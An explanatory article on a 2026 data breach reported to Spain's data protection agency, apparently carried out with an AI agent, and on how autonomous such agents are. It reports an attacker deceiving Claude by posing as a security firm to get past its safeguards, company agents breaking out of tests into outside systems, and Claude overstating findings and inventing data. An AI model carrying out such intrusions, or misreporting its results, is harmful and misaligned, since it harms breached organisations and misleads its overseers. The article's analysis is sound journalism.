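# The AI-agent data breach reported to Spain's data protection agency in September 2026

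## What are an AI agent, a vulnerability and a personal data breach?

On 14 September 2026 Spain's data protection agency, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach in which the attacker had reportedly used an AI agent. According to the organisation that suffered the breach, the agent searched for weaknesses, logged in to a system, found a flaw in an application, altered personal data and gained access to invoices. The AEPD did not name the organisation or the attacker, or say when the attack happened. *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos analiza un posible ataque ejecutado* (Infobae, 2026) reported that the AI model was also unnamed and was described only as well known.

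### AI agents

An AI agent is software in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps, using tools and choosing each step based on the result of the last. A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that continues whatever text it receives. Most people know language models through chatbots, which answer a user's question and then do nothing more until the user types again.

An AI agent can receive a goal, plan intermediate tasks, use tools, run code, consult sources, interpret results and adapt its actions to what it finds, according to the AEPD's description, reproduced in Telecinco's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado* (2026). The agency regards this as a qualitative change from earlier criminal uses of AI, such as writing phishing messages (fraudulent messages that imitate a trusted sender) or translating scams.

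The language model inside an agent only produces text, and the rest of the agent is fairly ordinary software. A program gives the model the goal and a list of available tools, which might include a web browser, a calendar or a means of running code. The model's output names a tool and an instruction for it. The program carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This cycle repeats until the output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit on the number of steps.

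The AEPD's *Agentic artificial intelligence*, guidance issued in February 2026, gives the harmless example of arranging a business trip. An agent with access to an employee's calendar detects an upcoming journey. It contacts accommodation services over the internet, looks up the exchange rate and the weather forecast, checks the transport routes, makes the purchases and sends the employee the itinerary. Suppose the route check shows that a railway line is closed on the day of travel. A chatbot might already have recommended the train and finished its work. The agent responds to the closure by searching for flights, and if the only suitable one lands late at night, it may go back and look for a hotel nearer the airport, without anyone having written out that sequence beforehand.

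The agency acknowledges that the line between chatbots and agents is blurry. Many chatbots can now search the web, and many store facts about a user between conversations, which a language model cannot do without an added memory component. A chatbot with enough of these additions is effectively an agent.

The AEPD calls an agent autonomous if it can operate without constant human intervention, including in how it divides up a task and which sources it consults. The term does not mean that the agent chose its own purpose. The agency attributes an agent's behaviour to the developers who built it, the people who deployed and configured it, and the user who set its goal and gave it tools. It also distinguishes four degrees of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent proposes and a person acts. In between, the two may work together, or the agent may act subject to consultation or approval. At the highest,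 the agent acts and a person observes. Software at any of these levels counts as an agent, so readers can infer little from the label alone about how much a person did.

The February guidance was for organisations that want to use agents on personal data they already hold. In the September case, an outsider used an agent against an organisation. The technology is the same, and the AEPD's definition of an agent doesn't depend on whether the goal is lawful.

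### Vulnerabilities, logins and credentials

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. It may be a programming error, such as a website that opens its administrator's controls to any visitor, or a careless setting, such as a shared folder that anyone on the internet can read. The AEPD's guidance refers to an international security standard and defines a vulnerability more broadly, as a weakness in an asset that a threat can exploit, with a potential impact. That would include an unlocked filing cabinet. The narrower definition is enough for the Spanish case because the flaw was reportedly in an application.

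A vulnerability scan is a systematic search for such flaws. Security teams routinely scan their own systems to find and repair them. An attacker may scan for the same flaws without permission, in order to exploit them.

Logging in means proving an identity to a system and receiving the permissions of an account. Credentials provide the proof. They can be a password, a cryptographic key, or an access token, which is a string of characters that a system issues so that a person or program doesn't have to enter a password each time. Software can present credentials just as a person can, and the system may be unable to tell the difference.

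An intruder can get into a system by logging in with a stolen password or by exploiting a flaw in its software. With a stolen password, the intruder uses software that is working as its makers intended. Exploiting a flaw makes the software do something they did not intend, and may require no password at all. Changing the password fixes the first problem and repairing the software fixes the second, but neither remedy fixes both.

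An intrusion can involve both a login and a software flaw. An ordinary account usually has narrow permissions, but a flaw in the application may let its holder exceed them. According to the organisation in the Spanish case, the system accepted a login and the agent then found a flaw in the application. The phrase "successful login" does not establish how the attacker got the credentials or whether they belonged to someone else.

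Stolen credentials are a common problem with or without AI. In its annual report, *Memoria Anual 2025*, the AEPD identified them as the usual means of entry in that year's largest breaches. Attackers used them to enter web applications or corporate VPNs, the private connections staff use to reach an internal network from outside. The agency considered a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone, the most effective defence.

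### Personal data breaches

Personal data are information about an identified or identifiable person, such as a name and address, a hotel booking or an invoice made out to a particular customer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations handle such information. It defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to personal data being lost, destroyed or altered, or to someone seeing or obtaining them without authority.

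A personal data breach can be an accident, and an attack can be serious without being a personal data breach. For example, thieves who copy only the designs for a new engine have committed a crime but taken no personal data.

Regulators sort breaches by what happens to the data:

- In a confidentiality breach, the wrong people see them. A clinic emails one patient's test results to another.

- In an integrity breach, the data change when they should not. A clerk types a new address into the wrong customer's file, and that customer's letters start going to a stranger.

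- In an availability breach, people who need the data cannot get at them. A flood destroys a school's only copy of its pupils' records.

A single breach can be of more than one kind. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Locking personal data this way is a breach of availability, and the attack is also a breach of confidentiality if the attacker copied the data. In the Spanish case, if the notification is accurate, access to the invoices was a breach of confidentiality and the alteration of personal data was a breach of integrity.

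Integrity breaches are much rarer than confidentiality breaches in the agency's figures. The AEPD's *Julio 2026 Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026) covers 888 notifications that organisations filed through the agency's online form that month. Of these, 863 reported a loss of confidentiality, 71 a loss of availability and 40 a loss of integrity, with some breaches in more than one group. Integrity breaches can also be hard to repair. A record that an intruder has changed may look like any other, and the organisation needs an earlier copy or a reliable log to find out what the record contained before.

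Of the breaches notified in July, 644 were malicious and 185 accidental, with the intention unknown in the remaining 59. Many were mundane. Organisations reported sending data to the wrong place in 53 notifications, losing a device or having one stolen in 25, and sending emails that exposed recipients to one another in 15. The most common cause, at 497, was unauthorised access to data in an information system. An attack with an AI agent would presumably fall under that heading, because none of the 17 causes in the agency's breakdown separates out attacks that used AI.

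### Controllers and processors

The GDPR assigns different duties to controllers and processors. A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a company hires a travel agency to arrange its employees' trips, the company is the controller and the agency is a processor.

An AI agent is neither a data controller nor a processor. The AEPD treats it as a means of handling data, and argues that the basic legal analysis of booking a business trip is the same whether an office assistant, a travel agency or an AI agent does it. The agency recommends starting from the human version of a task because mentioning AI can create a "technological fog". Responsibility stays with the organisations involved, and a company that supplies an agent as an outside service may be a processor.

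Hotels, for example, are controllers of their guests' data, and the firms that run their booking software are generally processors. In its July figures, the AEPD attributed much of the recent rise in notifications to breaches at such businesses. Outsiders had obtained guests' booking details, then contacted the guests, claiming there was a problem with the payment and asking for money. A hotel must deal with such a breach under the GDPR even if the weak point was in its supplier's system. The agency added that hotels should choose only suppliers that can guarantee adequate security.

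Each controller has its own duty to notify, so one failure at a processor can produce many notifications, which makes the number of notifications a poor measure of the number of attacks. The AEPD found that an incident at a single processor caused breaches at multiple controllers in March 2026, according to Telecinco's *La AEPD recibe más de 3.000 notificaciones de brechas de datos personales* (2026). Monthly notifications rose from 287 in February to 786 in March.

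In the AI-agent case, the agency referred only to "the affected organisation". That organisation filed the notification, which suggests it was a controller. Whether the application belonged to the organisation or to a supplier is not public.

### The AEPD and how it learns of breaches

The AEPD is an independent public authority that supervises compliance with the GDPR in Spain, alongside regional authorities with narrower remits. It handles complaints, publishes guidance and can impose penalties. It has also been preparing to supervise certain AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Its president is Lorenzo Cotino. His deputy, Francisco Pérez Bes, whose position is new to the agency, announced the AI-agent case on the agency's blog in *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*. The announcement is a commentary on a notification, not a legal decision.

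Organisations must notify the agency of a breach that is likely to put people's rights at risk, and must also tell the people affected if the risk is high. For less serious breaches, an internal record is enough. The agency received 2,765 notifications in 2025 and, as Telecinco reported, 4,556 in the first eight months of 2026. It probably learns of most breaches from the organisations that suffer them, since it lists just 14 cases that it opened on its own initiative in 2025. The comparison is rough, because those cases need not have concerned breaches and complaints from the public can also bring breaches to light.

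A notification gives the AEPD the organisation's own version of events, often an early one. Of the 888 online notifications in July 2026, 422 were initial rather than complete reports, and another 158 added information to an earlier report. A notification doesn't necessarily lead to an inquiry. According to the AEPD's annual report, the agency referred 11 of the 2,765 notifications from 2025 for further investigation. All 11 involved severe breaches and signs that the organisation had not taken proper care.

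Pérez Bes, the AEPD deputy, made the same reservation about the AI-agent case. He wrote in the announcement that the available information came from the affected organisation's notification, and that the agency still had to analyse it before drawing any conclusions.

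## What happened, according to the AEPD?

Almost everything publicly known about the attack comes from two sentences in the AEPD blog post that Pérez Bes published on 14 September 2026. They summarise what the affected organisation told the agency in its notification. The rest of the post is caveats, background on AI agents and advice.

### The sequence of events

The two sentences give the events in this order:

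1. The agent started a search for vulnerabilities in "generic files" (*archivos genéricos*).
2. It logged in successfully.
3. Once it was in the system, it began to search the application for vulnerabilities autonomously.
4. That search succeeded.
5. The result allowed the agent to modify personal data and access invoices.

The post doesn't define "generic files", which is not an established technical term. Readers cannot tell where the files were, who was supposed to have access to them or what made them generic. It is also unclear whether the agent found anything there, because the Spanish verb is *inició* ("started") and the sentence then describes the login without giving a result.

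The largest gap in the account is how the agent got from the first search to the login, which the post joins with the word "and". The agent may have found something in the files that let it log in, as most people will assume. It may also have found nothing useful and then used credentials that the attacker already had. In that case, the files had no bearing on the outcome, and the organisation's problem was an account that an outsider could use. The answer also affects how much of the break-in was the agent's own work.

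The steps after the login are only slightly clearer. The post mentions both "the system" and "the application" but doesn't specify whether they were the same thing. It describes the agent as looking for "vulnerabilities" but doesn't give the number it found, so the "flaw" in most summaries of the case could have been several flaws.

The last step is also somewhat ambiguous. According to the post, the agent's discovery "allowed" it to modify personal data and access invoices. The natural reading, in Spanish as in English, is that it did both, though the word could literally mean only that it was able to. "Access" could mean that the agent opened a few invoices or that it copied thousands. The difference matters because an organisation can't recall copies by closing off access to its own system.

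### Reported, not confirmed

According to the post's opening sentence, the incident *habría sido ejecutado* (literally "would have been carried out") by means of an AI agent. Spanish grammarians call this use of the tense the conditional of rumour, and it is common in newspapers. A paper that writes that a minister *habría dimitido* means that the minister has reportedly resigned, without vouching for it.

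English has no equivalent verb form, so a translator has to add "reportedly" or "allegedly", which an editor can easily cut. Italian does have such a form, and LaPresse's *Spagna, rilevato primo possibile attacco da parte di un agente AI autonomo* (2026) kept the doubt with *avrebbe utilizzato* ("reportedly used").

The post uses the conditional for two claims about the case: that an AI agent carried out the incident, and that a third party used the agent to link different phases of an attack. Without those claims, the case would be an ordinary breach, one of hundreds that organisations report each month.

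The agency was less careful elsewhere in the post. It described the sequence of events in two sentences in the plain past tense, as if the facts were established. The title doesn't use the conditional either, and refers to a breach "caused by an attack executed by means of an AI agent". Someone who read only the title could reasonably conclude that the AEPD had confirmed the story.

The next paragraph rules that out, though Pérez Bes cautioned that the agency had yet to analyse the organisation's account. Even an honest early account can be wrong. A breached organisation may also have an incentive to exaggerate, since a novel AI attack may sound more forgivable than an old flaw that nobody had fixed. Nothing public suggests that this organisation did so.

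The post describes the language model only as well known. Pérez Bes also cautioned that using a particular model does not imply that anyone had compromised the model or its provider's infrastructure, or that the tool was designed for malicious activity. An attacker can use a model without breaking into the company behind it, because anyone can open an account with most providers, and some capable models are free to download and run on a private machine.

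The phrase "well known" does little to identify the product, because it fits several downloadable models as well as the commercial chatbots. LaPresse took it to suggest one of the chatbots, which is a fair guess. The type of model would matter to an investigator because a company that runs a model on its own servers may have records of what the attacker did with it, while the developer of a downloaded model generally has none.

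### What is not public

The AEPD has not named the organisation or its sector. The agency used the word "organisation", which covers town councils, hospitals, universities and charities as well as companies, although much of the press called it a company. It could realistically be a public body, since public bodies filed 102 of the 477 notifications that the agency received through its online form in June 2026 (AEPD, 2026).

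The post describes the attacker only as *un tercero*, "a third party", which could be one person or a group. It gives no motive and doesn't mention a ransom demand.

The agency's post also doesn't give the date of the attack or of the notification. September 2026 is only when the agency published the post. The attack must have happened earlier, but it could have been days or months earlier. The post doesn't say how long the agent was in the system, how the organisation noticed it, or how the organisation knew it was an agent.

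The scale of the harm is unknown as well:

- The number of people affected is not public. It could be a handful or many thousands.

- The post does not say which personal data the agent modified. A misspelt street name and a changed blood type would both count.

- It is unclear whether the organisation has restored the original data, or whether it can.

- The post does not say whose invoices the agent reached. Infobae described them as invoices *de terceros*, belonging to third parties, but those words are not in the post's account of events.

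Without these facts, nobody outside the organisation and the agency can judge how serious the breach was. The AEPD publicised it because of the reported method and did not claim that the damage was unusually large.

### How the news spread

The post appeared on a Monday. The next day EFE, Spain's national news agency, distributed a report, which Telecinco published and Infobae cited. Both outlets attributed the facts to "sources" at the AEPD, but the wording closely follows the post, so the attribution may not indicate an insider with separate knowledge of the case.

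Reuters had also reported the case in English by 15 September. Its text is available in The Straits Times as *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*. Reuters said the AEPD did not immediately reply to a request for comment and had not said when it would finish its review.

*The Register*, a British technology news site, followed on 16 September. On 17 September, *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) gave one of the more careful English summaries, which said that the AEPD had yet to analyse the organisation's account. Constantin credited *The Register* with the first report in English, but Reuters was earlier.

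Most of these outlets relied on the post or on one another. LaPresse took the story from the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo*, and TechRadar's *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans before accessing files* took it from *The Register*. None of them found another independent source, so the amount of coverage isn't evidence that the original account is reliable. Each retelling could also have introduced errors.

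### Errors in the coverage

The most serious mistake is in the headline of La Región's *Primer ataque notificado de una IA que entró en la Agencia Protección* (2026), which describes the AI as entering the data protection agency itself. The AEPD received the notification, and nothing in its post suggests that anyone broke into its systems. The error may have come from a sentence in the article that places the agency's name directly after "the affected organisation", as though the two were the same.

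Other outlets removed the doubt. Telecinco changed *habría sido ejecutado* to *ha sido ejecutado*, "has been carried out", although it kept the agency's caveat further down. Its headline also said the AEPD had given notice of the first attack by an AI agent. The agency had actually received the notice, and it was the first such notice to reach the agency, not necessarily the first such attack. IT Masters Mag's *AEPD confirma el primer ciberataque con AI en España* went further and presented the agency as confirming the first AI cyberattack in Spain, when it had confirmed only that a notification existed. The same article attributed the attack to "an individual", which is narrower than the post's "third party".

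TechRadar wrote that a "thorough investigation" was under way. The post says only that the information must undergo analysis, which may be just a routine review of the file.

#### How the agent got in

Several reports added their own details about what happened between the first search and the login. TechRadar wrote that the agent logged in using the target's "publicly accessible files". In its post, the AEPD described the files as generic, which does not mean public, and did not say that they led to the login. TechRadar's version makes the organisation look careless, as if it had left the means of entry where anyone could find it. That may turn out to be true, but the AEPD has not said so.

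A television report, *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos detecta por primera vez*, from the Spanish channel Cuatro, was much less accurate. It explained the case by describing a computer that searches social networks for the names and birth dates of people's relatives and uses them to guess passwords. The post does not mention social networks or guessed passwords. Cuatro also said that the agent had found and stolen the financial information it was looking for, and that such an attacker leaves no trace. The post mentions access to invoices, not theft, and does not indicate what the agent was looking for. The attack evidently did leave traces, because the organisation was able to describe it step by step.

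Two other versions differ on who did what. According to *Spain says it has seen first AI agent hack* (Kobie, 2026), hackers logged in and then released the agent inside the system. In the post, the agent performed both the first search and the login.

LaPresse mistranslated the Spanish phrase *el agente atacante* ("the attacking agent") as *l'aggressore* ("the attacker"). Because the article elsewhere uses that word for whoever deployed the agent, the whole sequence appears to be the work of a person. In the translated sentence, this person searches the application "autonomously", which is an odd way to describe a human's actions.

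Reuters added a phrase about human involvement that is not in the post. In the version published in The Straits Times, the agency considered the case relevant because a third party had allegedly used an agent for several stages of an attack "with limited human intervention". The corresponding sentence in the post says that the third party used the agent to link the phases successfully, but does not specify how closely anyone was supervising it.

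#### Names and dates

Pérez Bes is the deputy at the AEPD, whose March newsletter lists him as *adjunto* (AEPD, 2026). Some of the English-language press misstated his title. Kobie called him the head of the agency, and TechRadar called him "president and deputy".

*Agentes de IA y ciberataques* (Gandolfi Díaz, 2026), a column by a Chilean law lecturer published the following month, wrongly says that the AEPD announced the case in July. The post announcing it is dated 14 September. The column also discusses an incident that did happen in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The author may have confused the two dates. Readers who rely on the column could wrongly conclude that the Spanish attack took place before the end of July.

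### Since September

The AEPD does not appear to have made any further statement on the case as of early December 2026. It has not announced the result of its analysis, named the organisation or corrected the original account.

The agency has continued to publish on AI agents in general. In late October it advised people who use agents to set clear limits on them, avoid granting permanent authorisations and review what the agents store, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). That advice was about the risks of a person's own agent, not an outsider's agent breaking in. On 23 November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Sector Update* (2026), a law firm's digest, still listed the case as a first notification received by the AEPD.

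The AEPD's silence is weak evidence about what it has found. The agency may still be analysing the notification, or it may have finished without finding anything it felt obliged to publish. It refers very few notifications for further investigation, so closing the file without an announcement would be normal.

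## How much did the agent do by itself, and how could anyone know?

Much of the coverage called the attack autonomous, which could refer to who chose the target, who started the agent, who chose each step, or who could have stopped it. When a traveller tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to Rome, the agent picks the websites, compares the fares and pays on its own. The booking is autonomous in its steps, but the traveller chose the destination, started the agent, and can call it off at least until it has paid.

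Reports of the Spanish case often failed to separate whether a person had set the agent to work from whether it had carried out the steps alone. Cuatro described an unattended process that no human directed, but its example had a person telling the AI to enter a computer system and find certain information. Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* referred to an agent "acting on its own". Xataka's *Un agente de IA ha protagonizado un ciberataque en España* called the agent an autonomous virtual attacker, although the article began with the AEPD's statement that a third party had reportedly used it. *Alerta*, from the Portuguese site Pplware, was more careful, describing an agent that had acted without direct human intervention at each stage, which leaves room for a person at the beginning and at some of the stages.

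### Who chose the target and started the agent?

The AEPD wrote that a third party had reportedly used the agent "as an instrument" (*como instrumento*) to link phases of the attack. This is the best published evidence that a person was behind it. If the agent was an instrument, someone presumably started it and meant it to do something of this kind, but the claim comes only from the organisation.

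The same sentence does not make clear who chose the target. The attacker may have named this organisation, or may have set a broader goal and left the agent to find a victim. In the second case, the attacker might not have heard of the organisation until afterwards.

Infobae went further, attributing to the AEPD in one article a clarification that a person had selected the target and put the agent into operation. Another Infobae article made the same claim without attribution. The claim that a person selected the target appears in neither the AEPD's account of the attack nor the EFE dispatch, which Infobae also carried as *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* (2026). The writers may have spoken separately with the agency, but more likely someone expanded "a third party used an agent" into what such a person would normally do. That guess is sensible and probably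 correct, but it shouldn't be treated as confirmed by the AEPD.

### Directed attacks and unintended intrusions

Several outlets connected the Spanish case to incidents in which AI companies' own agents had entered outside systems during tests. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Around the same time, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the open internet. By September, IT Masters Mag was reporting four such cases at Anthropic.

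People started those agents and gave them tasks, but did not ask them to enter those particular systems. In the Spanish case, the attacker reportedly wanted the agent to break in. Kobie introduced the case with the story of agents that "went 'rogue'", which could make readers think the Spanish agent had done the same. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, distinguished the cases and took the word "instrument" to imply that an attacker had used the agent deliberately.

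The natural reading is that someone directed the attack, though it is unclear how the organisation would have known. A directed attack and an unintended intrusion can look much the same from inside the affected system. In both, requests arrive, an account logs in and data change. OpenAI and Anthropic could explain their incidents because they had run the tests and knew what they had asked for. The Spanish organisation could not have known what the agent's user wanted without evidence from elsewhere. It may have assumed that there was an attacker, as most victims would.

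### Who chose the steps?

In the AEPD's account, the agent performs every step from the first search to the invoices. The phrase "autonomously" (*de forma autónoma*) appears only once, describing the search for vulnerabilities after the login. This is weak evidence that a person guided the agent up to that point, because Pérez Bes may just not have repeated the phrase, and the account is only two sentences summarising somebody else's notification.

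How the agent logged in matters more. Xataka noticed that this was unexplained, and Pplware reported that the agent had obtained valid credentials itself. If that is right, the agent did one of the most important parts of the break-in, but if the attacker supplied the credentials, the agent's contribution was mostly what it did once inside.

Even for the later search, "autonomously" is a weaker description than it sounds. A conventional vulnerability scanner also works through a long list of checks unattended once someone starts it. An agent can adapt to what it finds, but the account of the attack includes no example of this agent doing so. The agency also uses the word to exclude only *constant* human intervention, so it would still be accurate if a person had checked on the agent every few minutes or approved its riskier actions.

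The agent therefore probably chose at least some of its own actions during one stage of the attack. The published facts don't support a more precise estimate, such as a percentage.

### Who could have stopped it?

The AEPD has not said whether anyone was watching the agent. Whoever ran it could presumably have ended the attack by closing the program, but only if they were watching. The attacker might have been asleep, or might have watched every step and let the agent continue. The attack could reasonably be called autonomous in either case, even though the agent was supervised only in the second.

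Other people may have been able to intervene. If the model ran on a provider's servers, the provider could have closed the attacker's account had it noticed in time. If the attacker had downloaded the model, no company could have cut off the attacker's access to it. The organisation could have blocked the account the agent was using or taken the application offline. It is not public whether the organisation did either, or whether the agent had already finished.

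Infobae reported that Pérez Bes called human supervision indispensable. He was writing about the people who defend an organisation's systems, so his remark is not evidence about whether the attacker supervised the agent.

### Evidence that an agent was involved

An organisation that finds an unfamiliar login and altered records can infer that someone broke in, but it needs more evidence to show that a language model chose the steps in the attack. That evidence could come from the model's provider, the organisation's server logs, traces in requests or files, or the attacker.

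When a model runs on a company's servers, that company usually has the best evidence, because the user's instructions and the model's outputs pass through its systems. If the company has kept the records, an investigator can read what the person asked for, see which actions the model proposed and count how often the person stepped in. The records may also connect the activity to an account and a payment, but an investigator can't use them to identify the person behind a false name or find out what the attacker did with other software. They also include the results the model reported, which may differ from what happened on the victim's system. If the attacker ran a downloaded model, such records may exist only on the attacker's own machine.

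Server logs are the evidence a victim is most likely to have. They typically list the requests that reached a system, with the time, the sender's network address and the account involved. They can be good evidence of what happened to the data. The pace of the requests can also rule out someone typing by hand, because nobody fills in several forms a second, but not ordinary automated tools, which have worked at that speed for decades.

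An investigator can learn more from the pattern of the requests than from their pace. A simple script sends the same requests whatever response it gets, whereas an agent can read an unexpected error message and try something relevant a moment later. Many such adjustments in quick succession would suggest a language model, though a skilled person with well-written scripts might produce something similar. Neither pace nor pattern shows who chose the target, and the logs may not show an approval that took a person two seconds.

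Requests and files sometimes contain more direct clues. Many programs include their own name in the requests they send, and an agent may leave behind code or notes that look as if a model wrote them. Such clues can point to a particular product, but they are weak proof on their own, because the sender can put any name in a request and a person may have run code that a model wrote.

An attacker's confession could include information that logs cannot provide, such as why they picked this organisation and whether they were watching the agent. Investigators would have to check it against other evidence, because the attacker might exaggerate the AI's role to appear sophisticated or less to blame, and might not know everything the agent did.

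The AEPD has not said which of these kinds of evidence the organisation relied on. The agency described the language model as well known, which is a small hint that the organisation had more than the speed of the requests. The notification presumably identified the model in some way, and the organisation could not normally have done that from timing alone. It may have found a trace that named the product, or the provider may have contacted it, but it may also have guessed.

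### A case in which the provider had the records

A 2025 espionage campaign is a useful comparison because Anthropic, which ran the model involved, investigated the attack and published its findings. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

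The company could answer all four questions about autonomy, at least in outline. People chose the targets and started the agents. Claude chose most of the steps, including how to search the targets' systems and how to sort the stolen data. It returned to the operators for approval before moving from reconnaissance to breaking in, before using stolen credentials to reach further systems, and before the final decision on which data to take. The operators could therefore have stopped the attack at several points, and Anthropic eventually cut off their access.

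Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. In a shorter summary, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

The report gives timings for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and using it to get in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, while the operator spent five to 20 minutes. Any single percentage for "autonomy" depends heavily on what one counts. The human share of the time in either example was between about 1% and 14%, but the human share of the most important decisions was much larger, because the operator decided whether the attack went ahead.

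#### How good was Anthropic's evidence?

Anthropic based its estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but the report does not include the calculation. At its peak, the campaign involved thousands of requests, often several per second. The summary first gave the rate as thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the day after publication. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person to have read and approved every action, which supports the claim that Claude often worked unsupervised.

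Another of Anthropic's arguments is less convincing. The company concluded that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a human reader, because it took in far more data than it put out as text. But a request for a one-page summary of a large database would produce the same imbalance.

Anthropic also calculated the human share from an incomplete total. The company acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. If the operators spent days planning the campaign, using other tools or studying the results elsewhere, Anthropic would have missed much of that work. The AI may therefore have done less than 80 percent of the whole operation, although that figure may be about right for the work Anthropic could observe.

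According to Anthropic, Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That model was from 2025, and the one in the Spanish case may not have been as unreliable. Still, an investigator who found an agent's own notes on an attack would need to check them against the victim's logs.

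#### Outside criticism

Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's report. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt, and Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had not published any indicators of compromise, the digital traces attackers leave in systems. CyberScoop reported that Beaumont also criticised a lack of transparency and argued that existing means could achieve what the report described. Others told CyberScoop that the report confirmed their fears about AI-enabled hacking. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* described a split over how autonomous the operation had been.

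Beaumont's complaint about missing traces is the most useful of these for judging the evidence. With indicators of compromise, other organisations could have looked for the same attackers in their own systems, and outsiders could have checked part of the account. The indicators would probably not have shown how much of the work Claude did, because an outsider would need to see the exchanges between the operators and the model, which Anthropic held. The company wrote that it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations, so they may have seen evidence that is not in the public report.

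Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get models to do things the models would not do for anyone else, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Anthropic reported that the operators had claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and had presented the attack as a series of routine tasks, which looked harmless when separated from their purpose. This at least partly explains how Claude might have cooperated, although readers still have to take Anthropic's word for what was in the records.

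In the summer of 2026, the AI companies' own agents broke into outside systems without being told to, which makes it much harder to doubt that agents can do this kind of work. That makes the Spanish organisation's account more plausible but doesn't show that it is correct, since a person with ordinary tools may still have carried out the attack.

### Did the attacker bypass the model's safeguards?

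Simon Phillips, chief technology officer at the security firm CybaVerse, found the Spanish case troubling because it implied that the attacker had managed to "jailbreak" an advanced model or otherwise get past its safeguards, Muncaster reported. Jailbreaking a model means getting it to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

Phillips may be right. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers deceived Claude to get its help, and someone using a commercial chatbot for an attack might well have to do something similar. But his inference depends on the model having had safeguards that covered these requests, and the published facts don't establish that. The AEPD described the model as well known rather than advanced. LaPresse guessed that it was a commercial chatbot, which would support his inference, but it may have been a downloadable model with weaker safeguards.

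A commercial model might also have complied without any special effort by the attacker. Security teams routinely search applications for vulnerabilities, and a model may be unable to tell whether the person asking has permission. If the safeguards failed to detect the attack, the attacker had no need to bypass them. Stretching Phillips's phrase "otherwise bypass" to cover this case would make it mean little more than that the model helped.

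The AEPD's caveats about the model don't settle the matter. The agency only warned against assuming that the tool had been developed for malicious purposes. Pplware reported as a fact that it had not been, which would make it likelier that the tool had safeguards. The agency also said that the attack does not imply a compromised model or provider. That is compatible with a jailbreak, because an attacker can use prompts to get a model to help without altering the model or breaking into the provider's servers.

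## Was it the first attack of its kind, and does it show a trend?

The Spanish case was the first breach reported to the AEPD in which the attacker had reportedly used an AI agent. It was not the world's first attack with an AI agent and, as Infobae pointed out in its early coverage, it may not have been Spain's first either.

The AEPD could easily have missed an earlier case. A victim may not realise that the intruder was an agent, and if an attack does not affect personal data, the victim has no data breach to report. If other Spanish incidents came to light, it would be hard to tell whether they happened first, because the date of this attack is not public.

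Several other attacks have also been described as firsts. Anthropic called the 2025 espionage campaign the first reported case of AI-orchestrated espionage. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) covers an attack on Taiwan. The Associated Press's *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) describes the first attack the EU had reported that used an AI tool. These claims can all be true because each is about a different kind of first. The Spanish claim is the narrowest, since it covers only breaches reported to one agency.

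### Other directed attacks

Criminals were using agents to steal personal data at least a year before the AEPD's announcement. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic's records of its own model are strong evidence that an agent took part. It did not name the victims, so outsiders can't easily check the harm.

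#### Taiwan, July 2026

An attack on Taiwanese government systems came about two months before the AEPD's post. Dream, an Israeli security firm, published a reconstruction of it on 12 August. Over four days in early July, the attackers reportedly compromised 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies (Hulea, 2026, *The synthetic employee on your network*).

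Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the incident and said its monitoring units had noticed unusual activity in July, according to SecureWorld, which is good evidence that the intrusion happened. The claim that it was fully autonomous rests mainly on Dream's reconstruction, and SecureWorld itself described a system that appeared to need "minimal human steering" rather than none. Hulea, an IT consultant, considered the "first fully autonomous" label sensational.

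#### The Dutch institute, September 2026

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a mostly volunteer organisation that looks for software flaws and warns the people whose systems have them. Attackers broke into its own systems on 21 September, a week after the AEPD's post. Its incident response team, DIVD CSIRT, opened a case the next day and published its first post on 24 September. The stolen data included volunteers' email addresses, which could help someone impersonate them, according to Xataka's *La IA está rompiendo todas las barreras de la ciberseguridad*.

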